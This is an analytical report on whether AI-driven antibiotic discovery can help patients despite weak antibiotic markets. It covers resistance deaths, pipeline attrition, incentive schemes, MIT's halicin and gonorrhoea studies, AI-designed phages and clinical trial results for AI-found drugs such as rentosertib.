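# Whether AI drug discovery helps patients when the market for the drugs fails

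## How an antibiotic reaches patients and why it earns little

Antibiotics are medicines that kill bacteria or stop them from multiplying. Doctors use them to treat infections and to make other treatments, such as hip replacements and chemotherapy, much safer. But bacteria evolve, and antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them, grows as the drugs are used. Medicine will therefore need new antibiotics indefinitely.

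AI drug discovery uses machine-learning models to find or design molecules that might become medicines. Cesar de la Fuente, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the discovery problem for antibiotics "essentially solved", as Burnett reports in *Antibiotics Are an Economic Failure* (2026). But after discovery, somebody has to pay to test the molecule in animals and people, manufacture it and get it into hospitals, and then a doctor has to prescribe it. If AI makes discovery much faster but the later steps lack money, how much does health improve?

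### The need for new drugs

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest estimate of the harm from resistance. It estimates that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if ordinary drugs had worked against every resistant infection, and 4.71 million fewer if those infections had not happened at all. The first figure counts deaths *attributable* to resistance, and the second counts deaths *associated* with it. The attributable figure matters more for drug development, because a perfect new antibiotic would do roughly what that estimate assumes, which is to make resistant infections treatable.

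The forecast for 2050 is 1.91 million attributable deaths and 8.22 million associated deaths. IHME, the research institute that led the work, estimates a total of more than 39 million deaths over 25 years. These figures are rough because they rely on statistical modelling, including for countries with no data.

Naghavi and colleagues also modelled how many deaths two changes would avert between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group with an extra outer membrane that keeps many antibiotics out, would avert 11.1 million. Better care of severe infections and better access to antibiotics would avert 92 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of better care. The 92 million is more than twice the 39 million deaths expected from resistance itself, so it must include many people whom existing drugs could have saved. Still, much of the possible gain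 does not depend on new drugs.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports 21,129 resistant bloodstream infections in England in 2025, up 16.8% from 2019, and an estimated 2,318 deaths among people with resistant Gram-negative bloodstream infections. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that resistant infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, against a target of a 5% fall. Over the same six years, the English health service cut its total antibiotic use by 10.7%. Officials rightly count that as progress, but it shrinks the market for companies that are paid by the dose.

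### From molecule to prescription

Researchers first screen large numbers of compounds, testing them against bacteria in a dish or on a computer, and keep the few that look promising. Chemists then alter these molecules to make them stronger, less toxic and longer-lasting in the body. The best becomes a candidate, a molecule that a developer has chosen to turn into a medicine but no regulator has yet approved. The candidate then goes through preclinical work, the laboratory and animal tests that come before the first dose in a person.

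Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 usually tests safety in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for an effect in a modest number of patients, and phase 3 tests safety and effect in a larger number. If the regulator approves the drug, the developer must then pay for manufacturing, safety monitoring, sales and any further studies the regulator requires, often in children. Patients can benefit only after that, and only if their doctors prescribe the drug.

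The later stages take most of the time. *Recent advances and challenges in antibacterial drug development* gives an average of 10.1 years from discovery and preclinical work to authorisation. For new drugs in general, *Informing the development of β-lactam—β-lactamase inhibitor combinations* (2026) gives 8.7 years from the request to start human trials to US approval. The two averages cover different sets of drugs, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but both imply that patients would still wait years if discovery were instant. Some drugs take much longer. GSK discovered gepotidacin, a new type of antibiotic for gonorrhoea and urinary infections, in 2007, and Burnett says it took 18 years to reach the market.

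Most antibiotic candidates fail. About 30% of the lead compounds in preclinical testing may go on to human trials, according to *Multi-year analysis of the global preclinical antibacterial pipeline* (2024). *Leaks in the Pipeline* (Prasad, Seiple and colleagues, 2022) cites a success rate of 16.3% from phase 1 to US approval for antibacterial drugs between 2011 and 2020. Multiplying the two rates gives about one success for every 20 preclinical compounds. A financial model from the World Health Organization (WHO) gives better odds, at one in eight. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* (2026) puts the odds at one in 15 for antibiotics generally and one in 30 for new classes, which are the most needed.

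Prasad and colleagues reviewed 13 antibiotic candidates for Gram-negative infections that developers abandoned between 2010 and 2020, most of them after phase 1 for safety reasons. BAL30072, from the Swiss company Basilea, had passed four-week toxicity studies in rats and marmosets. But it raised a marker of liver injury to abnormal levels in almost all healthy volunteers, in some cases within three days. A model that could predict toxicity in people might have prevented that, but faster screening would not have. Money also plays a part, though it is hard to tell how large, because companies disclose little about why they stop. *Analysis of the Clinical Pipeline of Treatments for Drug-Resistant Bacterial Infections* (2022) lists toxicity and commercial concerns as more common reasons for dropping an antibacterial than weak effect or resistance.

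Many antibiotic candidates are already waiting to enter human trials. *Non-Traditional Antibacterial Agents Relevant to the WHO 2024 Priority Pathogens* (2026) cites WHO's February 2025 count of 232 antibacterial products in preclinical development and notes that far fewer get into trials, partly for lack of funding. The number in human trials fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. WHO classed only 15 of those 90 as innovative, and just five of the 15 target the bacteria that WHO ranks as most critical, according to a summary at AMR.Solutions (2025), a site that follows antibiotic policy. More preclinical candidates would help if they were better than the existing ones, but otherwise they will face the same wait.

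### Why sales are small

Antibiotics are not especially expensive to develop. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (2024) puts the expected cost of an anti-infective drug, counting failures and the cost of capital, at $379 million, against $879 million for drugs overall. Other methods give much higher totals. ASPE's *Understanding Markets for Antimicrobial Drugs* (2023), a brief from the policy office of the US health department, has a median of about $1.5 billion for recently approved antimicrobials. That is still half the figure for cancer drugs, and the gap between the two groups in early sales is far wider.

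| Recently approved drugs (millions of 2018 dollars) | Median cost of development and approval | Median sales in the first nine quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobials | 1,507 | 28 |
| Other short-course hospital drugs | 1,796 | 33 |
| Cancer drugs | 3,123 | 272 |

Hospitals give the non-antimicrobial drugs in the middle row in short courses and are paid for them in the same way as for antimicrobials, and these drugs sold barely better. Much of the trouble seems to come from being a short-course hospital drug in the United States, whatever the drug treats. This is only a hint, because the sample is small and nine quarters is early in a drug's life.

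Antibiotics earn little partly for medical reasons. A course lasts days, while a patient with diabetes or heart disease takes tablets for years. Few patients need a new antibiotic. ASPE cites an estimate that only about 1% of treatment opportunities for Gram-negative infections in US hospitals involved bacteria resistant to every first-line antibiotic. Hospitals also have stewardship rules, which hold new antibiotics back to slow the spread of resistance to them. Burnett points out that doctors may therefore keep a drug in reserve while its patent gives the maker a monopoly, and use it more freely only once competitors can sell cheap copies.

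The way hospitals are paid also discourages them from using new antibiotics. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and many private insurers pay a hospital a fixed sum per admission, set by the patient's diagnosis. If an old generic costs $100 a course and a new antibiotic costs $5,000, a hospital that chooses the new drug receives the same payment and ends up $4,900 worse off. This mostly doesn't apply to cancer drugs, because Medicare calculates payment for each one separately. Medicare offers add-on payments for some new antimicrobials and has raised them from 50% to 75%, but ASPE notes that stakeholders report that the paperwork burdens hospitals and that the payments may do little to change which drug a hospital pharmacy chooses.

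A 2018 analysis of sales data that ASPE describes found that hospitals used colistin, an old, cheap antibiotic with known toxicity, more often than newer drugs with better results and fewer side effects. This is partly because developers usually run non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is no worse than the standard one by more than a fixed margin. *A Comparative Assessment of Approvals and Discontinuations of Systemic Antibiotics* (2023) reports that all 15 antibiotics for use throughout the body that US regulators approved between 2012 and 2021 rested on such trials. Because these trials aren't designed to show that a new drug is better, a pharmacist deciding whether to pay fifty times as much for one has little evidence to go on.

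### What market failure means

In textbook economics a market fails when it lacks one of the conditions of perfect competition, such as free entry or equal information, and society ends up with the wrong amount of a good. Sertkaya, Berlind and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Market Challenges for Antimicrobial Drug Development in the United States*, observe that every drug market fails by this test, and they prefer to speak of "market challenges". The point is fair, but the looser phrase loses something. A narrower definition serves better here: a market failure exists when the benefit of a drug to society exceeds what its seller can collect. It blocks a worthwhile drug when

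B > C > R,

where B is the benefit to society, C the cost of developing and supplying the drug, and R the revenue that the seller can expect.

The gap between B and R for antibiotics arises partly because many people benefit from the drugs without paying the seller. Curing one patient protects others who would have caught the infection. A drug that works against resistant bacteria makes surgery safer for everyone who has an operation, including the great majority who never take it. Future patients benefit if the drug still works when they fall ill. Each use also breeds some resistance, which nobody pays for, so selling more of the drug raises R now but lowers B later.

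But low sales do not prove that B exceeds C. Spellberg, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sustainable solutions to the continuous threat of antimicrobial resistance* that the best-known commercial failures, including that of plazomicin's developer, came from a market working normally, because the companies charged premium prices for drugs that addressed no unmet need. They judge that seven of the 29 antibiotics they list as new to the US market since 2000 clearly addressed an unmet need and that two perhaps did. Fourteen of the 29 treat MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*, and the later ones added little.

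Much of this is persuasive, particularly about MRSA, but the tally gives little weight to backup drugs. A fourth drug against the same bacterium may be worth little today but a great deal once the bacterium resists the other three. Spellberg and colleagues reply, in effect, that one or two drugs per resistance mechanism are usually enough. ASPE, which favours new incentives, concedes that valuing such products is a considerable challenge. Even so, it is fairly clear that an AI model that produces many near-copies of existing drugs adds little to B, however quickly it works.

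### Push, pull and delinkage

Governments and charities have two main ways to close the gap. One is push funding, which uses grants and investments to pay for research and development before approval and so reduces the developer's share of C. A typical example is CARB-X, a partnership that funds early antibacterial projects. In November it announced a further $60 million over four years from the Novo Nordisk Foundation (CARB-X, 2026). Push funders share the risk of failure, but they generally don't cover costs after approval.

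A pull incentive is a payment or privilege that a developer earns only by bringing a useful drug to approval. It raises R and leaves the risk of failure with the developer. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (2026) identified 28 such incentives, 20 of them already in operation in Europe, the United States or Japan. Under a policy that the European Union agreed in late 2025, for example, a company that registers a priority antimicrobial can earn an extra year of market exclusivity and apply it to a different, more profitable medicine.

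Many pull incentives still pay developers more when hospitals use more of a drug, which conflicts with stewardship. Delinkage separates what a developer earns from how much of the drug it sells. *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* (2025) distinguishes partial delinkage, where the developer receives a yearly payment on top of sales income, from full delinkage, where the payments replace sales income. The best-known attempt at delinkage is the English subscription scheme, which pays a fixed yearly fee for access to a drug.

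### Why antibiotics are a good test

Antibiotics allow discovery and payment to be studied separately. Researchers have used AI intensively in antibiotic research, and the medical need is well documented. Several companies won approval for an antibiotic and then ran out of money, so scientific failure cannot explain what happened to them. Governments have also begun to change how they pay for antibiotics, which gives some evidence on whether money changes the outcome.

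The results will not apply unchanged to every weak market. Many children in poor countries need vaccines that their families cannot afford, and nearly every dose does good, so a donor can help by promising to buy. In 2009 the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to guarantee a price for a pneumococcal vaccine for low-income countries, and according to Burnett, Pfizer and GSK had products that met the terms by 2011. But a rich country's health system can afford a last-resort antibiotic and wants to use as little of it as possible, so a promise to pay per dose would reward the use it is trying to limit. Both problems occur together in some places. Naghavi and colleagues expect the highest death rates from resistance in 2050 in south Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean, where many hospitals will need these drugs often and struggle to pay for them.

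## Laboratory studies of antibiotics found with AI

Most of the evidence that AI can find antibiotics comes from a few university laboratories, especially James Collins's at MIT. Researchers train a model on a list of molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped bacteria from growing in a dish, without giving it a theory of how antibiotics work. The model then predicts the label for untested molecules. Several compounds found this way have cleared infections in mice. It is much less clear how much time or money the method saves in developing an approved drug.

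### How the models work

The work starts with an ordinary laboratory screen, in which researchers add each molecule to its own culture of bacteria and measure the growth. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) counted a molecule as active if it cut the growth of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that also causes urinary and bloodstream infections, by at least 80%, and as inactive otherwise. This cutoff loses information, because it treats a molecule that cut growth by 79% the same as one that had no effect. But Collins says in *AI Discovered Antibiotics*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the team had too little data to predict exactly how much each molecule would cut growth.

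The model is a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. Each bond starts with a short list of numbers that describes it and the atoms at its ends. The network repeatedly updates each list using the lists of neighbouring bonds, so each list describes an increasingly large part of the molecule. It then combines the lists into one for the whole molecule, adds some standard chemical properties, and uses the result to calculate a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the molecule will stop the bacteria from growing. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the laboratory results. Stokes and colleagues combined the scores of 20 such networks to reduce the effect of peculiarities in any one network.

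On molecules kept out of training, the model scored 0.896 on a standard measure of ranking. This means it would score a randomly chosen active molecule higher than a randomly chosen inactive one about 90% of the time.

To find new antibiotics, researchers score every molecule in a library and sort the list. They remove molecules that look toxic or closely resemble known antibiotics, and buy and test some of those near the top. This can only find molecules already in the library. Generative design can produce molecules that no chemical library contains. According to MIT News, Collins's group took it up for that reason.

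Generative software proposes new molecules in several ways. A variational autoencoder, as described in *Accelerating antibiotic discovery through artificial intelligence* (2021), is a network that learns to compress example molecules into a few numbers and rebuild them. Feeding it new numbers produces new molecules. A genetic algorithm makes small changes to existing molecules, keeps the versions that score best, and repeats.

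Both methods need a way to score molecules. According to Foster, in *AI helps uncover new antibiotic candidates against drug-resistant gonorrhea*, Collins's group used the same gonorrhoea model to rank library molecules in one study and to score newly designed ones in another. The scoring model's mistakes therefore carry over to generative design, which may make them worse because software that searches for high scores will also find molecules that score highly by error.

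### Halicin

Stokes and colleagues used a small training set of 2,335 molecules. They built it by combining 1,760 molecules from a library of approved drugs with 800 natural products and removing duplicates. Of the molecules in the set, 120 stopped *E. coli* from growing. Collins recalls that AI specialists told the team not to bother with so little data.

The team then scored the 6,111 molecules in the Drug Repurposing Hub, a collection of compounds that researchers have studied for human diseases. They tested the 99 highest-ranked molecules that were new to the model, and 51 of them stopped *E. coli* from growing. Only two of the 63 lowest-ranked molecules did. The team looked among the 51 for a molecule that was still under investigation, differed in structure from the training molecules and had low predicted toxicity. One compound, which others had studied as a treatment for diabetes,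 met all three conditions. The team named it halicin, after HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bacteria need a difference in acidity across their membranes for energy, and halicin seems to kill them by collapsing that difference.

After finding halicin, Stokes and colleagues retrained the model and scored 107 million molecules from an online database in four days. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* (2026), a review, mistakenly describes halicin as the product of this search. The team chose 23 high-scoring molecules that looked unlike any known antibiotic, and eight of these slowed the growth of at least one of five bacterial species. This test was easier than halicin's because a molecule could pass by acting on any of the five, and at a concentration up to 64 times what halicin needed against *E. coli*. Two of the eight were potent against a broad range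 of bacteria.

Collins compares the hit rate of about 51% in the halicin search with well under 1% for a random screen. That comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the Drug Repurposing Hub contains drugs and near-drugs rather than random chemicals. About 5% of the training molecules, which were also mostly drugs, were active without AI selection, but that is probably too high a baseline because the training set included the known antibiotics. The true improvement over ordinary screening may lie between tenfold and the more than fiftyfold that Collins's comparison implies.

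The paper also compares its model with five others. Four of them ranked halicin between 273rd and 1,987th, while the team's model ranked it 89th, just high enough to be among the 99 tested. This is weak evidence that the team's model was better, because the comparison uses a molecule that model had already picked, and another model might have found a different good one.

A higher hit rate would matter most if a shortage of hits had been the main obstacle. Stokes and colleagues write that high-throughput screening, in which robots test large libraries of molecules, has not produced one new clinical antibiotic since companies adopted it in the 1980s. They blame the libraries, which are expensive and contain too little of the kind of chemistry found in antibiotics. A model can address that problem by searching a much wider range of chemistry. But screening did find some hits, and none became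 a drug, so the extra hits from a model may also fail later in development.

Halicin worked against two bacterial infections in mice. The team infected skin wounds with *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a hospital bacterium, using a strain that resists the antibiotics doctors generally use against it. An hour later they began applying a cream containing halicin. After a day, five of the six treated mice had no detectable bacteria, while the untreated wounds held about 100 million per gram of tissue. The team also gave halicin by mouth to four mice infected with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. All four were clear of the infection after 96 hours, sooner than mice that received metronidazole, a standard treatment.

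These results are good, but they come from very small groups. Few patients start treatment as soon as an hour after infection. Neither test needed halicin to travel through the blood, because the cream went onto the wound and the oral dose went straight to the gut.

In *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave rats halicin by mouth and found that the animals absorbed little of it and eliminated it quickly. An oral drug like this can't treat an infection of the blood or lungs, so they propose halicin for gut infections, where poor absorption matters less. However, their mouse test of a gut infection doesn't quite support oral use, because they injected halicin into the abdomen. Single doses had low toxicity, but rats that took about 200 mg per kilogram of body weight every day for 90 days lost weight and developed slight kidney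 inflammation.

Later work has also weakened the early results on resistance. Stokes and colleagues grew *E. coli* with halicin for 30 days and found no resistant mutants. Zhang and colleagues exposed bacteria to low doses for 90 days, and the concentration needed to stop *Staphylococcus aureus* rose eightfold. Collins himself says that researchers who claim bacteria won't become resistant to an antibiotic are lying to themselves or to others.

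Halicin's potency varies between laboratories. Stokes and colleagues needed 2 micrograms per millilitre to stop their strain of *E. coli* from growing. Zhang and colleagues needed 8 for a different reference strain. *Halicin: A New Approach to Antibacterial Therapy* (2025), a Moroccan study, reports 16 for that strain and up to 64 for resistant bacteria from patients. *Halicin: A New Horizon in Antibacterial Therapy against Veterinary Pathogens* (2024) reports that the drug worked in mice against a bacterium that causes respiratory disease in farm animals, and recommends developing it for veterinary use.

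### Narrow-spectrum and designed compounds

Collins, Jonathan Stokes and their colleagues later used a similar model to find abaucin, which kills *A. baumannii* and few other bacteria. Like halicin, abaucin was an existing molecule that researchers had studied for another purpose. It interferes with the Lol pathway, which carries certain proteins to the outer membrane of Gram-negative bacteria.

Stokes's group then looked for other molecules that act on the same pathway and found enterololin. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* describes how the group screened about 11,000 molecules in the laboratory against a type of *E. coli* common in people with inflammatory bowel disease, then narrowed the hits by size and known chemical properties. These steps were conventional, but AI later helped the group find out how enterololin kills bacteria.

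Working out how a new antibiotic kills bacteria can be slow. Biologists usually grow resistant bacteria and see which genes have changed. Stokes and colleagues tried this with halicin but never obtained a resistant mutant, so they had to infer the mechanism from gene activity, dyes and changes in acidity. If a model can predict the drug's target, biologists know which experiment to do first. This shortens preclinical work but not the clinical trials. Enterololin still needs improvement, since it takes 16 micrograms per millilitre to stop the strain it is meant for.

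Doctors have good reason to want narrow-spectrum drugs like these, which spare harmless gut bacteria and put less pressure on other species to evolve resistance. But a narrow-spectrum drug suits fewer patients, and doctors have to know which bacterium is causing the infection before they prescribe it. Such a drug may therefore bring more benefit to society (B in the previous section) but less revenue to the seller (R). If AI makes narrow-spectrum drugs easier to find, there may be more drugs that are worth developing for society but unprofitable to sell.

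Collins's group published the best-known study of generative design in *Cell* in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* reports that the group scored more than 45 million chemical fragments as possible starting points, used software to generate more than 36 million complete molecules, and, after filtering, tested 24 in the laboratory. Seven of the 24 had selective antibacterial activity.

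Two of the seven compounds stood out. MIT's Antibiotics-AI Project reports in *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics* that NG1, a compound against gonorrhoea, and DN1, one against MRSA, both worked in animals. NG1 acts on LptA, a protein that helps build the bacterium's outer membrane. According to Foster, both compounds work differently from common antibiotics and belong to chemical families that chemists can modify further.

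Collins's group returned to ranking molecules for a study published in *Science Translational Medicine* in June 2026, according to Karolinska Institutet (2026), which took part. Boettner describes the steps in *Machine-learning how to overcome antibiotic-resistant gonorrhea*. The team first tested 38,650 molecules against the gonorrhoea bacterium, about 15 times as many as in the halicin study, and trained a model on the results. It then used the model to score about 6 million more and chose 213 for further work. Tests of potency, resistance and toxicity to human cells left two leads, A1 and MP20.

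| Study | Scored or generated by computer | Chosen for laboratory tests | Result | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin (2020) | 6,111 | 99 | 51 active | Mice and rats |
| Larger search by the same team (2020) | 107 million | 23 | 8 active | Bacteria in a dish |
| NG1 and DN1 (2025) | 36 million | 24 | 7 active | Mice |
| A1 and MP20 (2026) | 6 million | 213 | 2 leads | A1 in mice, MP20 on an organ chip |

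The share of active molecules falls from 52% to 35% to 29% across the first three rows. The tests differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a decline would be expected as researchers look for more novel molecules. Stokes and colleagues warn that a model becomes less accurate as the molecules it scores differ more from those it was trained on. The 2026 result isn't comparable because it counts only the leads that passed a series of tests.

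A1 blocks alanine racemase, an enzyme that the gonorrhoea bacterium needs to build its cell wall. No earlier small-molecule drug for gonorrhoea has targeted this enzyme. In infected mice, five doses of A1 over 24 hours significantly reduced the number of bacteria compared with no antibiotic. A test against an existing drug would be more informative, because no antibiotic is the easiest comparison to outperform. Melis Anahtar, who co-led the study, says that A1 needs more validation and chemical improvement before it could become a treatment. It is therefore a lead and not yet a drug candidate.

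The researchers tested MP20 on an organ chip, a small device with human vaginal cells on one side of a porous membrane and connective-tissue cells on the other. MP20 passed through the cell layers and killed bacteria on the far side, apparently by making their membranes leaky. The Live Science headline for Nahas (2026), *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea*, went on to say they had "cured it". Boettner says more modestly that MP20 significantly lowered the number of bacteria. The chip may matter as much as the AI model. Anahtar hopes chips made with human cells will show researchers why a compound fails and help them avoid perfecting a drug for mice only to redesign it for people.

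If A1 succeeds, it could plausibly treat gonorrhoea that has become resistant to zoliflodacin and gepotidacin, two new drugs that regulators recently approved. Anahtar expects resistance if doctors use them widely. In the past, resistance has appeared within five to ten years. Given how long development takes, a good lead found in 2026 might arrive at roughly the right time, but it would only be a backup drug until resistance spread.

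Cesar de la Fuente regards discovery as essentially solved. His group uses deep learning to find antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria, in the protein sequences of other organisms. Wan, Torres and colleagues (2024) searched extinct species in *Deep-learning-enabled antibiotic discovery through molecular de-extinction*. Torres, Wan and de la Fuente-Nunez (2025) searched archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, in *Deep learning reveals antibiotics in the archaeal proteome*. This approach saves time in the search because the software works on recorded sequences, so nobody has to collect and grow the organism.

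*Progress in the Identification and Design of Novel Antimicrobial Peptides* counts more than 120 antimicrobial peptides that deep-learning models identified in about three years, most of them without evidence from clinical trials. Some are very potent in the laboratory. One designed peptide, P076, stopped resistant *A. baumannii* at 0.21 micromolar. But enzymes in the body tend to break peptides down, and long peptides are usually more expensive to make than small molecules, so much work remains after a peptide proves potent in the laboratory.

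### Phages designed for one patient

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage attaches to a bacterium, inserts its genes, multiplies inside and bursts the cell. Most phages attack only certain strains, so doctors have to find one that matches each patient's infection. According to Radical Numerics (2026), a biotechnology start-up, researchers usually test a sample of the patient's bacteria against existing collections of phages, and if none works they try other collections, search the environment or engineer a new phage. A severely ill patient may not have time for this.

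In October 2026 the company announced that a patient with an antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* infection had received phages designed by its model, Omnii-1. The infection had also resisted the available phages, according to *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026). The patient received the designed phages under compassionate use, which lets doctors give a seriously ill person an unapproved therapy outside a trial when there is no satisfactory alternative.

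Omnii-1 works on genomes, and its training data included measurements of which phages infect which bacteria. It guided changes to the viral genes, which altered the leg-like parts the phage uses to grip a bacterium. It is hard to change what a phage attaches to without damaging its ability to assemble and multiply.

The company tested the model on 37 *E. coli* strains that were absent from its training data. Two phages covered 91.4% of the eligible strains, and Omnii-1 outperformed two specialised prediction systems. EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026) reports that the mixture also eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. The company has not disclosed whether the patient improved, so readers cannot conclude that the treatment worked or that it failed. The company says that even limited clinical details could identify the person,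 and that one patient could not establish safety or efficacy.

The model shortens the search for a phage that matches the infection. It is unclear by how much, because the comparison with other software measures accuracy rather than time. The result also provides little evidence about ordinary antibiotics, which a company can make in bulk and sell to any hospital. A phage designed for one infection may never have a second customer, so it would need a different kind of business, probably one paid to design and make a treatment for each patient. Regulators might also have to approve the process instead of each phage.

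### How far the compounds have got

No antibiotic molecule discovered with AI appears to have entered a human trial by December 2026. This is hard to confirm, because companies can start small phase 1 trials with little publicity and "discovered with AI" is a loose description. The statement that most AI-found peptides lack trial evidence also leaves room for an exception. But MIT's Antibiotics-AI Project, which counts nine antibiotics it has discovered or designed, lists animal infection models as the last step of its process. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* describes AI-found antibiotics as "clinically and biologically confirmed", which is misleading for halicin, its first example. The phage patient was treated outside a trial.

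The lack of trials doesn't show that the method has failed. Halicin is six years old and the other compounds are newer, which is still early for antibiotic development. More compounds may follow. Phare Bio, a non-profit that works with Collins's laboratory, has won a US government award of up to $27 million, which will help advance 15 AI-generated candidates, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Phare Bio Awarded Up To $27M from ARPA-H*. No human data yet support claims that AI-found antibiotics are safer or more effective than others.

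Researchers check for toxicity early. MIT's project has tested more than 100,000 molecules on three types of human cell, because a model trained only to find molecules that stop bacteria from growing will also select general poisons. These tests rule out plainly toxic molecules, but they are less likely to catch a drug like BAL30072, whose effect on the liver showed up only in people.

The screens were not designed to assess how hard a compound is to manufacture. MIT's project describes the 2026 gonorrhoea leads as readily available compounds, which a laboratory can order. Chemists have to make newly designed molecules from scratch, and Collins acknowledges that the computer libraries include some molecules that suppliers only think they can make. Tests on bacteria and mice need very little of a compound. The price of a course of treatment depends on how many steps the synthesis takes and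 how much material is lost at each step, which chemists usually work out much later.

Discovery was already cheap compared with later development. Collins says that a library of 37,000 compounds cost his project about $150,000, and that robot time to test about 40,000 compounds costs roughly $20,000. He puts preclinical development in the low millions of dollars per compound and says that the large costs begin with trials in people. AI could still save a lot of money in those trials if the molecules it finds fail less often. Researchers would need to follow many AI-found drugs through trials to learn whether they do, and they can't yet do this for any AI-found antibiotic.

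## How drugs found with AI have fared in clinical trials

No antibiotic found with AI appears to have entered a human trial, so the clinical evidence comes from other diseases. So far, drugs found with AI seem to pass phase 1 more often than other drugs, and phase 2 about as often. None had won approval from the US or European regulator by late November 2026, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, a website that keeps a tally. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the closest to approval, though the company that discovered it is reluctant to call it an AI drug.

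### Success rates

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) made the first count of these drugs, using the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 75 molecules had entered trials since 2015 and that 67 were still in trials in 2023. Another review, *Redefining drug discovery*, reports that 24 had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 and that 21 of them succeeded.

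The table compares the results with two baselines: the historical range that the reviews use, and the US Food and Drug Administration's general guide for the public, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs found with AI, to the end of 2023 | 80–90% | about 40% |
| Historical averages | 40–65% | about 40% |
| FDA's general guide | about 70% | about 33% |

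The size of the phase 1 advantage depends heavily on the baseline. With 21 successes out of 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 97%. This interval is just above the historical range but includes the FDA's 70%, so the advantage could be large or close to nothing. The phase 2 figure is based on even fewer molecules. Four successes out of ten, for instance, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between 12% and 74%.

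If the reported success rates are right, about 35% of AI-found molecules that enter trials get through both phase 1 and phase 2, compared with 16–26% of molecules historically. That would make each project worth more, even if AI-found molecules do no better than others in phase 2.

Jayatunga and colleagues take the phase 1 result as evidence that AI is good at finding molecules with drug-like properties. This is plausible, since chemists have decades of data on absorption and toxicity from which a model can learn. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Either explanation could account for the high pass rate. Telling them apart would require a control group of conventional projects with similar targets and owners, which the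 count lacks. A young company also has a strong incentive to move its only drug into phase 2, which could raise the phase 1 rate a little.

Phase 2 is harder because it tests whether the biological idea was right, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if its target is a poor one. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes several disappointments. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Exscientia stopped a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect.

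Newer counts are larger but less informative. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* lists 117 "AI-enabled" candidates from 63 companies in human trials by July 2025 but gives no success rate. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a recent paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that these drugs face the usual bottleneck in phase 2.

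All this evidence is about older AI. The drugs now in late trials came from software of around 2020 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given any of its drugs to a person by November. The trial record therefore can't rule out much better results from newer systems, but it gives no basis for predicting them either.

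### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest example of a drug discovered with AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate a molecule that blocks it. The team went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months, then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

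Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report the first trial in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, without telling patients or doctors who received what. The trial mainly tested safety, and the share of patients with at least one adverse event was similar in all four groups.

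The trial attracted attention for a secondary measure, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that the gain exceeds the roughly 80 ml that doctors regard as the smallest change that matters to patients.

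That makes the result sound more certain than it is. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml, so the true change could be well below 80 ml. The comparison with placebo is even less certain: a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 119 ml, with a range from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. This schedule also had the best result of the three, and singling out the best result tends to overstate the effect.

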